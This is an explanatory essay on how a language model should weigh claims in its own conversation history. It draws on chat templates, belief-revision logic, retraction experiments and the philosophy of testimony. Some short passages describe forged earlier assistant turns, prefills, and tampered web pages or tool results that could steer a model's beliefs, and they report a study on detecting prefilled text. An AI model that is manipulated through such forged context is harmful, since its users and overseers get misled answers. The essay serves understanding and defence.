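# Should a Language Model Believe What Its Own Conversation History Asserts?

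## What a conversation history contains and what believing it means

A language model is a program that has learned, from a large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are language models that their makers have trained further to play one speaker in a conversation. When such a model answers a question, it draws on what it learned in training and on the text it receives along with the question. That text is its context, or conversation history, and it includes whatever the model wrote earlier in the conversation.

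Much of a context consists of claims, any of which may be false. Users misremember, documents go out of date, and a model's earlier answer may have been a guess. People asked how much weight to give such claims long before computers existed. Logicians have studied how to revise a set of beliefs to accept a new claim that contradicts them. Philosophers have asked when one person should take another's word, and whether people may keep trusting a conclusion after forgetting their grounds for it. Their work is relevant to what a language model should conclude from its history, while researchers use experiments to find out what models actually conclude.

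Suppose a user writing a caption for an old photograph tells an assistant that the bridge in it opened in 1932, and asks if that is right. The assistant, which learned nothing about this bridge in training, answers that the bridge opened in 1932. The user then pastes in an engineer's report that gives the year as 1934, and asks again when the bridge opened. The history now contains three statements about the date, 1932 from both the user and the assistant and 1934 from the report.

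### How the transcript reaches the model

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the model produces a token that ends its turn. Every probability depends on the whole sequence so far, so the words the model has already written affect the next one just as the user's do.

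A chat appears on screen as an exchange between two parties, but the model receives it as a single string. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Special tokens mark where the user's message starts and ends and where the assistant's begins. These markers are a convention that each model learns in training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model but use different markers, and either would perform far worse with the wrong ones. If the software omits the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

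Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that Claude's interface for developers is stateless by default, so the developer's software sends the full history with each request. When the user in the example asks about the bridge a second time, the assistant can use its first answer only because the request contains it.

Each message in the history carries a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, lists five: system (OpenAI itself), developer (whoever built the application), user, assistant and tool. The application sets these labels, not the model, and developers may send assistant messages that the assistant never generated. Anthropic also allows this, and tells developers that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude". Its older models also accepted a prefill, in which the developer wrote the opening words of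 the current reply and the model continued from there. For models after Claude 4.5, the interface rejects prefills but still accepts invented earlier turns. The label "assistant" is therefore another claim in the transcript, about who wrote the message.

### Whose claims they are, and what the model can check

A model can compare a user's claim about the world with what it learned in training and with the rest of the conversation. It is harder to check who the user is, because the model cannot see who is typing or verify a stated profession. In applications that outside developers build, OpenAI notes, the model cannot even tell whether there is a user separate from the developer. How much this matters depends on the claim. The user is the best source in the conversation on what they want or where it hurts, but may only half remember the date a bridge opened.

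Pasted documents are labeled as part of the user's message, though someone else wrote them. A model can look for a date, an author, and contradictions, but it cannot tell from the text alone whether the user left out part of the document or changed a digit. Tool results, such as the output of a web search or a program the model ran, have a somewhat clearer origin because the model made the request that produced them. But an attacker can tamper with a web page, and a search can return a page about the wrong subject.

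By default, OpenAI gives quoted text, attached files and tool outputs no authority, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information and not obey them. This rule is about commands, though it is easy to misread as a rule about evidence. In the bridge conversation, the user's instructions outrank any in the engineer's report, but the report may well be the better source for the date. The assistant's own earlier messages rank at the bottom with tool outputs, which does not settle whether they are true. OpenAI has since revised the document, and according to its *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 version clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

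A model deciding whether to believe its own earlier statements might first check whether it really made them. The evidence that models can do this is mixed. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five open models read answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and some by the other four. Each model's predictions had lower entropy on its own text, meaning that it concentrated its probability on fewer continuations. In a second experiment, they wrote the first few words of an answer for Llama-3.1-70B, on a topic it was unlikely to have chosen, and asked it whether someone had prefilled the opening. In the five subject areas where short insertions reliably triggered detection, the model assigned "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the model's stored processing of the user's question with that of a question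 to which the inserted words would have been a natural reply, the probability fell below 0.01 in four of the five areas.

That result is consistent with a model comparing the text with what it was going to say, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check of earlier intentions against the words produced. Models have done worse on other tests. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that models systematically failed to recognise their own output. For *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), researchers asked 25 models whether the assistant, the user or the system had written the message just before the question. Seven met the criterion for recognising their own messages, which was to answer "you" for them at least 10 percentage points more often than for anyone else's. Asvin G. and Lindsey used older models and simple prompts, and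 they leave open how well models recognise their own text when it alternates with tool outputs and documents, as it often does in real use.

Judging whether an earlier answer was well founded is a bigger problem than establishing who wrote it. A model that compares the answer with what it would have said will accept a wrong answer that it gave in earnest, and probably a forged one that is similar. To judge the answer itself, the model needs the grounds for it, which may be gone. Many models write out some reasoning before they reply, but Anthropic's *Context editing* describes settings that clear old reasoning and old tool results from the history before it reaches the model, leaving only the answer.

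A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a conversation that outgrows the limit has to be shortened. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT does this by favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts are still available to the model. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes another method, in which Claude writes a summary that replaces the older turns, though developers can choose to keep recent turns word for word. OpenAI offers its own version, which carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" in a form not meant for people to read. A model can compare a summary with the turns that survive, but not with the text that the summary replaced. If the bridge conversation is reduced to "the bridge opened in 1932", the model can no longer determine whether the claim came from a user, a document or an earlier answer, or that anyone disagreed.

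### Belief as a difference between two answers

To ask whether a model believes its history, one needs something to measure. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, put the same question to a model twice, once on its own and once after a stretch of conversation or reading. If x is the question, y an answer and c the context, a belief shift is the change

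$$p(y \mid x, \varnothing) \;\to\; p(y \mid x, c),$$

where the empty-set sign stands for no context at all. The answer a model gives in a particular context, or the probability it gives to an answer, is its stated belief in that context. How far it believes what the context asserts is then the distance between its stated beliefs with the context and without it.

In the bridge example, an experimenter can ask when the bridge opened, first in a fresh conversation and then at the end of the exchange. The first question must give the bridge's full name, since "the bridge" means nothing without the history. The difference between the answers shows the effect of the whole history. To find which statement caused the change, the experimenter can delete the user's remark, the report, or the assistant's first answer, one at a time, and ask again after each deletion. The definition covers both good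 and bad shifts, so it includes a model that corrects itself after reading a sound report and one that gives in to a bluff.

Its plainest limit is that models do not always act on what they say. Geng and colleagues also gave their models tasks in which the choice of a tool implied an opinion. After debates with another model, GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 54.7 percent of cases and its behaviour in 40.6 percent. For Claude 4 Sonnet the figures were 24.9 and 40.0 percent, so neither measure can be used in place of the other. They add that a model's internal representations may match neither, much as people adjust their survey answers to look better.

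A model can express its confidence in an answer in two ways. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, a critique of methods for changing the facts stored in a model, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out that a model can express 80 percent confidence by giving an answer a probability of 80 percent, or by producing, with near certainty, a sentence that states the answer and adds "I am 80% sure of it". An experimenter who looks only at the probability of the answer itself would wrongly conclude that the model is certain in the second case.

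It is also unclear whose belief it is. One school holds that language models, having learned from the writing of countless people, simulate speakers and have no beliefs of their own. On this view, an assistant that repeats "1932" is playing a speaker who would say so. Hase and colleagues weigh this view against the argument that further training for truthful and consistent answers gives a model real beliefs, and they conclude that nobody yet knows how far such training achieves this. The measure of difference works on either view, since it needs only the model's answers. But it cannot distinguish a model that has become convinced from one that is playing along, for instance by using a date as a premise in a story.

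### Weighing the claims about the bridge

How large should the difference be? Hase and colleagues take as their standard Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a degree of belief. Let H be the claim that the bridge opened in 1934 and E a piece of evidence, such as a sentence in the transcript. In its most convenient form the rule is

$$\log\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} \;=\; \log\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \;+\; \log\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}.$$

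The first two terms are the log-odds of H after and before the evidence. For a claim with probability p, the log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1−p), which is zero at 50 percent, positive above it and negative below. The last term is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. If someone would say "1934" whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio of that remark is 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the remark leaves the log-odds unchanged.

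Suppose that only 1932 and 1934 are possible, and that the assistant starts with no preference, at log-odds of 0. Suppose also that a user like this one would say "1932" with probability 0.6 if that were the right year and 0.2 if the right year were 1934. The remark is three times as probable if 1932 is right, so it lowers the log-odds of 1934 by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. Engineers' reports are more careful, so suppose this one would give 1934 with probability 0.9 if that were the right year and 0.1 if it were not. That ratio of 9 raises the log-odds by 2.20. The total is 1.10, or odds of three to one, so the assistant should put the probability of 1934 at 75 percent. Adding the terms is valid only if the sources are independent given the true year, meaning that once the year is fixed, what one source gives has no bearing on what the other gives.

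What a model should conclude depends as much on its starting point as on the evidence. Another model, which had seen the bridge in its training data and was already 90 percent sure of 1932, would start at −2.20. The same two statements would bring it to −1.10, so it should still think 1932 likelier and give 1934 a 25 percent probability. Hase and colleagues make the general point that two reasoners with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. So when a model does not accept what a document says, an experimenter cannot call it stubborn without knowing what it believed beforehand.

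An assistant could avoid this arithmetic by believing nothing in its history, which means giving every statement a likelihood ratio of 1. The first assistant would then stay at 50 percent no matter how many reports the user pasted in. The policy is also hard to follow, because the assistant knows about the bridge only from the conversation.

An assistant that believed everything in its history would have to believe that the bridge opened in both 1932 and 1934. Anyone who can write into the transcript, including a developer who invents the assistant's past answers, could also control what it believes. Hase and colleagues observe that virtually every public chatbot will at some point meet users who press false information on it, and that it will sometimes do better to doubt them. A milder policy is to treat each statement as independent evidence and add up the log-odds. If the assistant's own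 "1932" gets the same ratio as the user's, it takes another 1.10 off the total. The log-odds then return to 0 and the probability of 1934 to 50 percent, where they were before anyone mentioned a date. Whether the assistant's answer belongs in the sum depends on where the assistant got it.

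## Belief revision logic: adding and withdrawing claims

Suppose the user in the bridge conversation now says they confused the bridge with another one and asks the assistant to disregard the 1932 date. The assistant can drop the user's remark from its sum of log-odds, but it may already have used the remark elsewhere, such as in a photograph caption reading "Opening day, 1932". That caption would still be in the transcript, and nobody would have withdrawn it. Logicians have studied such cases since the 1970s. Their theory distinguishes accepting a claim that contradicts one's beliefs from giving up a claim without replacing it.

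### The AGM theory

The dominant theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It had roots in philosophy and in computer science, where programmers needed procedures for updating databases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Alchourrón and Makinson had previously studied changes in legal codes. AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences K, the belief set, which contains everything that follows from it, so K = Cn(K), where Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of the sentences in A.

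A belief set K can change in three ways. Expansion, written K+p, adds a claim p and whatever follows from it, and removes nothing. If p contradicts K, the result is useless, because in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. Contraction, K÷p, removes p along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest. Revision, K*p, adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent. Fermé (1999), in *Revising the AGM Postulates*, illustrates contraction with the belief that two men are compatriots. Someone who discards this belief leaves the question open and does not come to believe that the men are from different countries.

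AGM defines rational revision by eight postulates. Below, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∈ means "is in" and ⊆ means "is contained in".

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K*p = Cn(K*p)$ | The new belief set contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | $p \in K*p$ | The agent believes the new claim. |
| Inclusion | $K*p \subseteq K+p$ | The agent gains only the new claim and what follows from it together with the old beliefs. |
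| Vacuity | If $\neg p \notin K$, then $K*p = K+p$ | If the new claim contradicts nothing, the agent gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | $K*p$ is consistent if $p$ is | Only a self-contradictory claim can make the beliefs inconsistent. |
| Extensionality | If $p$ and $q$ are logically equivalent, $K*p = K*q$ | Wording makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | $K*(p \wedge q) \subseteq (K*p)+q$ | Learning two claims together yields no more than revising by one and then adding the other. |
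| Subexpansion | If $\neg q \notin K*p$, then $(K*p)+q \subseteq K*(p \wedge q)$ | It also yields no less, provided that the second claim is compatible with the result of the first revision. |

The Levi identity, after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two operations:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p.$$

The agent first withdraws whatever implies the opposite of the new claim, and then adds the claim. Suppose the assistant believes that the bridge opened in 1932 and that a bridge opens in only one year. Together these imply that the bridge did not open in 1934. To accept the engineer's report, the assistant must first give up one of the two beliefs.

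Logic alone does not determine which belief to give up. In AGM, the choice depends on a ranking of beliefs by entrenchment, meaning how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. General principles explain more than single facts do, so the assistant should keep the principle about bridges and give up the date. If p < q means that p is less entrenched than q, a belief q survives the withdrawal of p when p < (p or q). Since "p or q" is equivalent to "if not p, then q", q survives, roughly, if the agent is more confident that q would hold without p than it is in p. AGM does not supply the ranking. Hase and colleagues point out that philosophers have proposed many standards for deciding what to give up, and that none has won general acceptance.

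### Why the latest speaker always wins

The success postulate causes problems when claims come from several sources. An assistant that revised its beliefs by each statement in turn would believe 1932 after the user's remark, 1934 after the report, and 1932 again if the user repeated the remark. Anyone could make it believe any consistent claim by speaking last. If it also treated its own replies as inputs, it would have to believe whatever it had just written.

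The best-known rules for repeated revision do not help. The original postulates cover only a single change, so in 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more for sequences. One of them reads

$$\text{if } q \text{ implies } \neg p, \text{ then } (K*p)*q = K*q.$$

If "1932" rules out "1934", an assistant that reads the report and then hears "1932" must end up with the same beliefs as one that never saw the report. Another rule makes the earlier claim irrelevant if the later one implies it. The remaining two rules protect the earlier claim. If learning only the later claim would leave the agent believing the earlier one, the agent must also believe the earlier one after learning both in order. If learning only the later claim would not lead the agent to reject the earlier one, learning both in order must not do so either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that opinions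 differ widely on the many methods of repeated revision that logicians have built on these ideas.

Konieczny explains in *Dynamics of Beliefs* that AGM gives new information priority, as Success requires, because the theory assumes it is more reliable than what the agent already believes. In a conversation, newer information may not be more reliable. Konieczny also recounts an argument by James Delgrande, Didier Dubois and Jérôme Lang that if a series of messages describes an unchanging world, there is no reason to prefer the last one. Konieczny thinks several papers on repeated revision fail to distinguish more recent information from more reliable information.

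Logicians have several repairs, known together as non-prioritized revision. In credibility-limited revision, the agent has a set C of credible sentences. It revises by p if p is in C, and otherwise keeps its beliefs unchanged. Makinson's screened revision protects a core of beliefs and rejects any input that contradicts them. In semi-revision, the agent accepts a claim that conflicts with its earlier beliefs only if the claim has more epistemic value than they do. Selective revision lets the agent accept part of a claim, so an assistant that distrusted the user's exact date might still accept that the bridge opened in the 1930s.

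Delgrande, Dubois and Lang propose merging all the messages at once, each weighted by its reliability, so that their order doesn't matter. In their scheme, a claim with more weight overrides any number of claims with less. If we add log-odds instead, using the earlier figures for the bridge, two independent remarks like the user's would exactly cancel the report, and a third would outweigh it. Merging by strict priority is therefore safer when many sources are unreliable, but it ignores the evidence that their agreement provides. Both methods require knowing how reliable each source is, which is the subject of the theory of testimony.

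An assistant could also add the claim that someone said p, rather than p itself. Camargo (2026) notes in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* that AGM revises by p and does not represent the belief that someone gave the information that p. A transcript supplies beliefs about what someone said. The assistant can be certain, without contradiction, that one message gives 1932 and another gives 1934 while remaining undecided about which year is correct for the bridge. If the input is "the user wrote 1932", the assistant can accept it, as Success requires, and still decide whether to believe the user.

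### Mistakes and changes in the world

Sometimes the latest message should take priority because the world has changed since the earlier one. Logicians call incorporating such a change "update" and reserve "revision" for learning more about an unchanged world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If they learn that there is a book on the table, they should conclude that there is no magazine. If they learn instead that somebody has since put a book there, they should not conclude this, because the magazine may have been there all along.

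According to Konieczny, in revision the agent picks the most plausible of the situations that fit the new information, while in update it works out how the reported change would alter each situation it had thought possible. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proposed a practical method that attaches a time to every sentence. "The bridge is open to traffic" on Monday and "the bridge is closed to traffic" on Friday are then compatible, but two different years for the bridge's opening still conflict.

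The difference also affects how far to trust the speaker afterwards, because a user who gave the wrong opening year made a mistake, while one whose Monday statement has since gone out of date did not. When an assistant works on files or web pages, its history will often contain outdated statements because its actions change the things it described.

### When a conclusion outlives its premise

An AGM belief set does not distinguish what an agent learned from what it inferred. Many logicians therefore work with belief bases, which are finite lists of the sentences an agent holds independently. The agent derives its other beliefs from these sentences and gives them up when they lose that support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why this matters with two imaginary people, Abe and Bob. Both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal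 member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob infers the second from the first and his belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

A model that writes down a conclusion changes its list in a similar way. In the bridge conversation, let a be "the bridge opened in 1932" and b "the photograph dates from 1932". If the photograph shows the opening day, the assistant can also accept "if a then b", written a → b, and it infers b. As long as b is only an inference, withdrawing a removes b as well:

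$$\{a,\; a \to b\} \div a = \{a \to b\}.$$

Now let the assistant write b in a caption, and let it read every sentence in the transcript as an item in its belief base. The same withdrawal gives

$$\{a,\; a \to b,\; b\} \div a = \{a \to b,\; b\}.$$

The assistant still believes that the photograph dates from 1932, although it has lost its only reason for believing it. This is not a logical error, since b does not imply a, and contraction should remove no more than necessary. The assistant made its mistake earlier, when it entered a derived sentence as if it had independent support. The two lists have the same consequences before the withdrawal, so no question about the assistant's beliefs at that point would have revealed the difference.

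In 1979, before AGM existed, Jon Doyle described a remedy called a truth maintenance system, a program that stores each belief with the reasons for it. Such a system would record that b rests on a together with a → b. When the user withdraws a, the program follows the link to b and looks for another recorded reason. If it finds none, it stops treating b as a belief. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) traces how later logicians built on this work. Kernel contraction, a method logicians later devised for belief bases, uses a related idea. A kernel of b is a smallest set of sentences that implies b, and to give up b an agent must remove at least one sentence from every kernel.

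Deleting everything that an agent derived from a withdrawn sentence removes too much. Fermé quotes a 1983 example by Ronald Fagin, Jeffrey Ullman and Moshe Vardi, in which a database contains the entry that the firm Hughes supplies tiles to the Space Shuttle project. After a user deletes this entry, Hughes may still supply tiles to somebody, and the project may still use tiles from another firm, so the deletion alone does not determine which of these derived facts should be removed.

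A transcript falls somewhere between a bare list and a truth maintenance system, because it records the reasons for only some of its claims. A caption doesn't link to the remark it was based on, but an assistant that wrote "since the bridge opened in 1932, the photograph must date from that year" has stated its reason. If the user withdraws the opening date, the model still has to notice that the conclusion depended on it, because no separate program tracks the dependency. The problem is harder once the software has removed the reason from the history, because nobody can then recover the grounds for the conclusion.

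### The dispute over recovery

Whether a belief should return with its premise is a harder question. Contraction has its own postulates, and the most disputed of them is recovery:

$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p.$$

If an agent gives up p and then accepts it again, it must regain everything it believed before. This is often right. A person who stops believing that there is a dollar in their pocket, and then finds it, has the same beliefs as before. If the user says that the bridge was the right one after all, the assistant can sensibly restore its caption.

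The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to recovery. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then reveals that the book is a novel, so the reader gives up the belief that she had any child. Later a reliable source says that she did have a child. By recovery, the reader should again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, even though only the novel supports this. Someone who believes that Cleopatra had a son also believes, trivially, that if she had a child she had a son. Recovery requires the reader to keep this conditional after rejecting the book, so learning that she had a child restores the belief that she had a son.

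Belief bases avoid the problem. If the reader's list contains only "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", the reader removes both sentences when giving up the belief that she had a child, and adding "she had a child" later restores neither. Makinson defended recovery by arguing that the counterexamples rely on information about which of the agent's beliefs rest on which others, and that a bare belief set does not contain this information. Sven Ove Hansson, a leading critic of the postulate, replied that human beliefs always have such a structure. His reply is persuasive for transcripts because their sentences come from identifiable messages, and a user who discredits one document undermines every claim that rests on it alone. For belief sets, however, no one has yet found a plausible contraction operation that does not satisfy recovery.

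### What models do when support disappears

The first experiments on belief revision in language models added claims instead of withdrawing them. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, built a test called Belief-R from a task that the psychologist Ruth Byrne had used with people in 1989. A model reads that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It should conclude that she will study late. Then it reads either that she will study late if the library stays open, or that she will study late if she has textbooks to read. Most people keep their conclusion after reading about the textbooks but become unsure after reading about the library's hours, because the library might close.

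The researchers tested about 30 models, all now old, and averaged each model's accuracy over the two kinds of case. The best, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, reached only about 50 percent. Models that did well when the conclusion should change tended to do badly when it should stay, and asking for step-by-step reasoning helped little. The test also departs from AGM. The sentence about the library contradicts nothing the model has accepted, so by the vacuity postulate, a model that read the sentences literally should keep its conclusion. The expected answer depends on reading "if the library stays open" as "only if", as people commonly do, so a model that answers wrongly may have interpreted the sentence differently.

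In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested how ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters respond when a claim is withdrawn. In their simplest task, SimplePriority, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has, the one with the highest score. Suppose candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, B has priority, and the model answers B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and repeats the question, with the whole conversation, including the model's first answer, still in context. B is still correct because B has the highest score. In a matched version, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

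The models' first answers were almost always right. After the withdrawal, average accuracy was 93.1 percent when the answer should change and 46.7 percent when it should stay the same. In AGM terms, the models withdrew more than they had to. They often gave up a conclusion after losing one reason for it, even though another reason remained.

The averages hide large differences between models. When the answer should stay, Qwen3-32B scored 97.8 percent and Llama-3.1-8B 91.1, but Qwen3-14B scored 17.1 and the two OLMo models less than 1. Random guessing among three candidates would give 33 percent, so the weakest models were systematically abandoning the right answer. In one case, candidate S had lost priority but still had the top score of 837, and two Gemma models wrote that they chose X for having "the highest score at 774". They had excluded S altogether when they should only have removed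 its priority. The same mistake produces a correct answer whenever another candidate has the highest score, so the 93.1 percent overstates how well the models handle withdrawn claims.

Park and colleagues adapted three existing tests in the same way. In bAbI, the model tracks a person's location from reports of their movements. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it judges whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

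| Task | First answer | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with brief reasoning | Should change, with brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePriority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

FOLIO shows the same imbalance as SimplePriority. When the answer should change, the correct new answer is always "unknown", so a model that answered "unknown" after every withdrawal would be right in all of those cases and wrong in the rest. On bAbI, the models did slightly worse when the answer should change. Low scores on these three tasks also reflect the difficulty of the questions, since many of the models' initial answers were wrong.

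ProofWriter is the closest test of kernel contraction. Its statements can have several independent proofs, and withdrawing a claim either breaks all of them or leaves at least one intact. In an example that the researchers chose because many models failed it, all five models they examined overlooked the surviving proof. When the withdrawal broke every proof, Qwen3-32B wrote that the statement "cannot be derived" and then answered "false". This confuses contraction with revision, because losing every proof of a statement does not show that it is false.

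Asking for a brief reason before the answer raised accuracy in every "should stay" column, by 13 to 28 points. This would be expected if the models failed mainly because they didn't rederive what follows from the remaining premises, a step that AGM's closure postulate takes for granted. Telling the models what to do had much less effect. One instruction, "Keep the previous answer if it is still supported", is close to AGM's principle of minimal change. In five of the models, instructions of this kind raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points when the answer should stay, compared with 1.4 for general advice to be careful.

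Training worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned the same five models with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. Accuracy on cases where the answer should stay the same rose by an average of 32 to 53 points, depending on the task. Qwen3-14B went from 17.1 to 99.8 percent on SimplePriority. But models trained only on SimplePriority gained just 6.0 points on FOLIO, 2.0 on ProofWriter and 5.8 on bAbI, and Llama-3.1-8B got worse on FOLIO. AGM defines contraction for any belief set and any sentence, but the trained models seem to have learned something narrower, perhaps regularities of each task.

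In one experiment, Park and colleagues hid a model's first answer from the last position of the input by blocking attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens. If the written answer had been acting as independent support, hiding it should have made the models more willing to change. But when the answer should change, hiding it lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on SimplePriority and by 16.4 on bAbI. When the answer should stay, hiding the original evidence lowered accuracy on SimplePriority by 12.3 points, while hiding the first answer made almost no difference.

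These results show no sign that the models stuck to what they had written, but the test is weak. Information about the first answer can reach the last position through the tokens in between, and the researchers compared runs with separately generated first answers. The user also asked the question again immediately after withdrawing the support. The result might be different for a caption written forty messages earlier that nobody has asked about since.

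### Perfect logicians and degrees of belief

Hase and colleagues note two idealizations that limit AGM as a standard for language models. AGM assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent believes every consequence of its beliefs, and it treats belief as all or nothing.

Nobody is logically omniscient, and Almeida and Casals add that exact AGM revision is co-NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Hase and colleagues trained a small model, with 83 million parameters, on sentences about an artificial world in which, for example, a person's school made some occupations likelier than others. They then edited its weights to teach it new facts, such as a different school for one person. When a new fact should also have changed the answer to a related question, such as the person's occupation, the model answered that question correctly 1 percent of the time. It could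 also accept the sentence about the school without accepting a second sentence that called the first one true. The results show that a model can take in a sentence without its consequences, but not how a model handles a claim in its context, because the researchers edited the weights.

Levi answered the objection by saying that a belief set describes what someone is committed to believing, whether or not they have worked it out. On this reading, the models that overlooked a surviving proof in ProofWriter failed to meet a commitment, and AGM remains a fair standard for judging them. It is less useful for deciding how much effort they should spend. Hase and colleagues argue that an agent with other goals should not pursue consistency no matter how much effort it takes, and an assistant that rechecked its entire history after every message would have little time for its other tasks.

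The all-or-nothing objection is more serious. Given both the user's remark and the report, the assistant should put the probability of 1934 at 75 percent, which a plain belief set cannot express. Other theories do grade beliefs, as Bayes' rule does with probabilities. Ranking theory, which Spohn had set out by 1983, before the AGM paper appeared, gives beliefs degrees of firmness, and its rules for changing them entail the standard AGM axioms.

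An assistant that uses probabilities still needs to keep track of its reasons. The assistant reached 75 percent by adding log-odds of 2.20 for the report and −1.10 for the user's remark, for a total of 1.10. When the user withdraws the remark, the log-odds should return to 2.20, which gives 1934 a probability of 90 percent. An assistant that had kept only the total would have no record of how much the remark had changed it.

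## Testimony: weighing a claim by the reliability of its source

In the bridge example, the user's remark moved the log-odds by 1.10 and the engineer's report moved them by 2.20, but both figures were invented. A real assistant has to estimate such figures, and it usually knows little about the person typing. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for a claim a speaker offers to others. Since the eighteenth century, they have disagreed about what a listener needs to know about the speaker before believing the claim.

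### Trust by default or on evidence

Reductionists hold that a listener needs evidence that the speaker is reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they also require that this evidence not rest on testimony itself, and that the listener have no unanswered reason to think the claim false. David Hume took this view, and Elizabeth Fricker is among its modern defenders. On their account, trusting someone reduces to perception, memory and inference. A listener hears a claim, remembers that such speakers have usually been right, and infers that this one is right too. Reductionists worry mainly that listeners would be gullible if they didn't need such evidence. A reader could then justifiably believe an anonymous blogger just because they had no reason to doubt the post.

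Anti-reductionists, among them Thomas Reid, C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge, think people have a right to believe what they hear unless they have reason to doubt it. Reid compared testimony with perception, arguing that people naturally tend to tell the truth, to believe others, and to sense when somebody is not to be trusted. Coady objected that nobody can confirm, as reductionists require, that people generally speak the truth, because a listener would have to check Alice's statements against Bill's, and Bill's against somebody else's.

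Some reductionists therefore ask only for evidence about the particular speaker, subject and occasion. But a traveller who asks a stranger for directions to a hotel has hardly any such evidence, and still seems justified in following them. Jennifer Lackey gives an example that counts against the anti-reductionists. Someone sees aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English, and reads in it that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no particular reason to doubt this, but it would be odd to believe it.

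When an anonymous user says that the bridge opened in 1932, an anti-reductionist would let the assistant believe it until the engineer's report gives it a reason to doubt. A reductionist would first want grounds for believing it, such as knowing that people who caption old photographs usually get the dates about right. But a language model can almost never meet the reductionist condition if it is read strictly. What the model knows about people's reliability comes from text that people wrote, so its reasons for trusting testimony are themselves testimony. Reid's defence doesn't apply well to a model either, because a model has no guarantee that its training gave it a good sense of whom to distrust.

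The two sides disagree about when a listener may believe a speaker. With Bayes' rule, a listener can instead work out how much a claim should change their confidence, and so trust it a little when believing it fully would be rash.

### What a report is worth

Take a question with four possible answers and a source that gives the right one with probability r. When the source is wrong, it picks one of the three wrong answers at random. Suppose it says X. If X is right, the probability of this was r. If X is wrong, the source had to make a mistake, with probability 1−r, and to land on X among the three wrong answers. The log-odds of X should therefore move by

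$$\Delta = \log\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \log\frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

At r = 0.25 the shift is zero, because a source that is right a quarter of the time does no better than chance. Below that the shift is negative, and the source's choice of X becomes a reason to prefer the other answers. A source that is right 70 percent of the time has a likelihood ratio of 2.1/0.3, or 7. A listener with no idea of the answer gives X a probability of 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying by 7 gives odds of 7 to 3, a probability of 0.70. A listener who starts with no idea should therefore end up exactly as confident as the source is accurate. But a listener who had good grounds to put X at 1 percent should move only to 6.6 percent on the same report.

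In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, Hume held that a witness can make a miracle more likely than not only if "the falsehood of his testimony would be more miraculous" than the event. In terms of odds, the likelihood ratio of the testimony must exceed the prior odds against the event.

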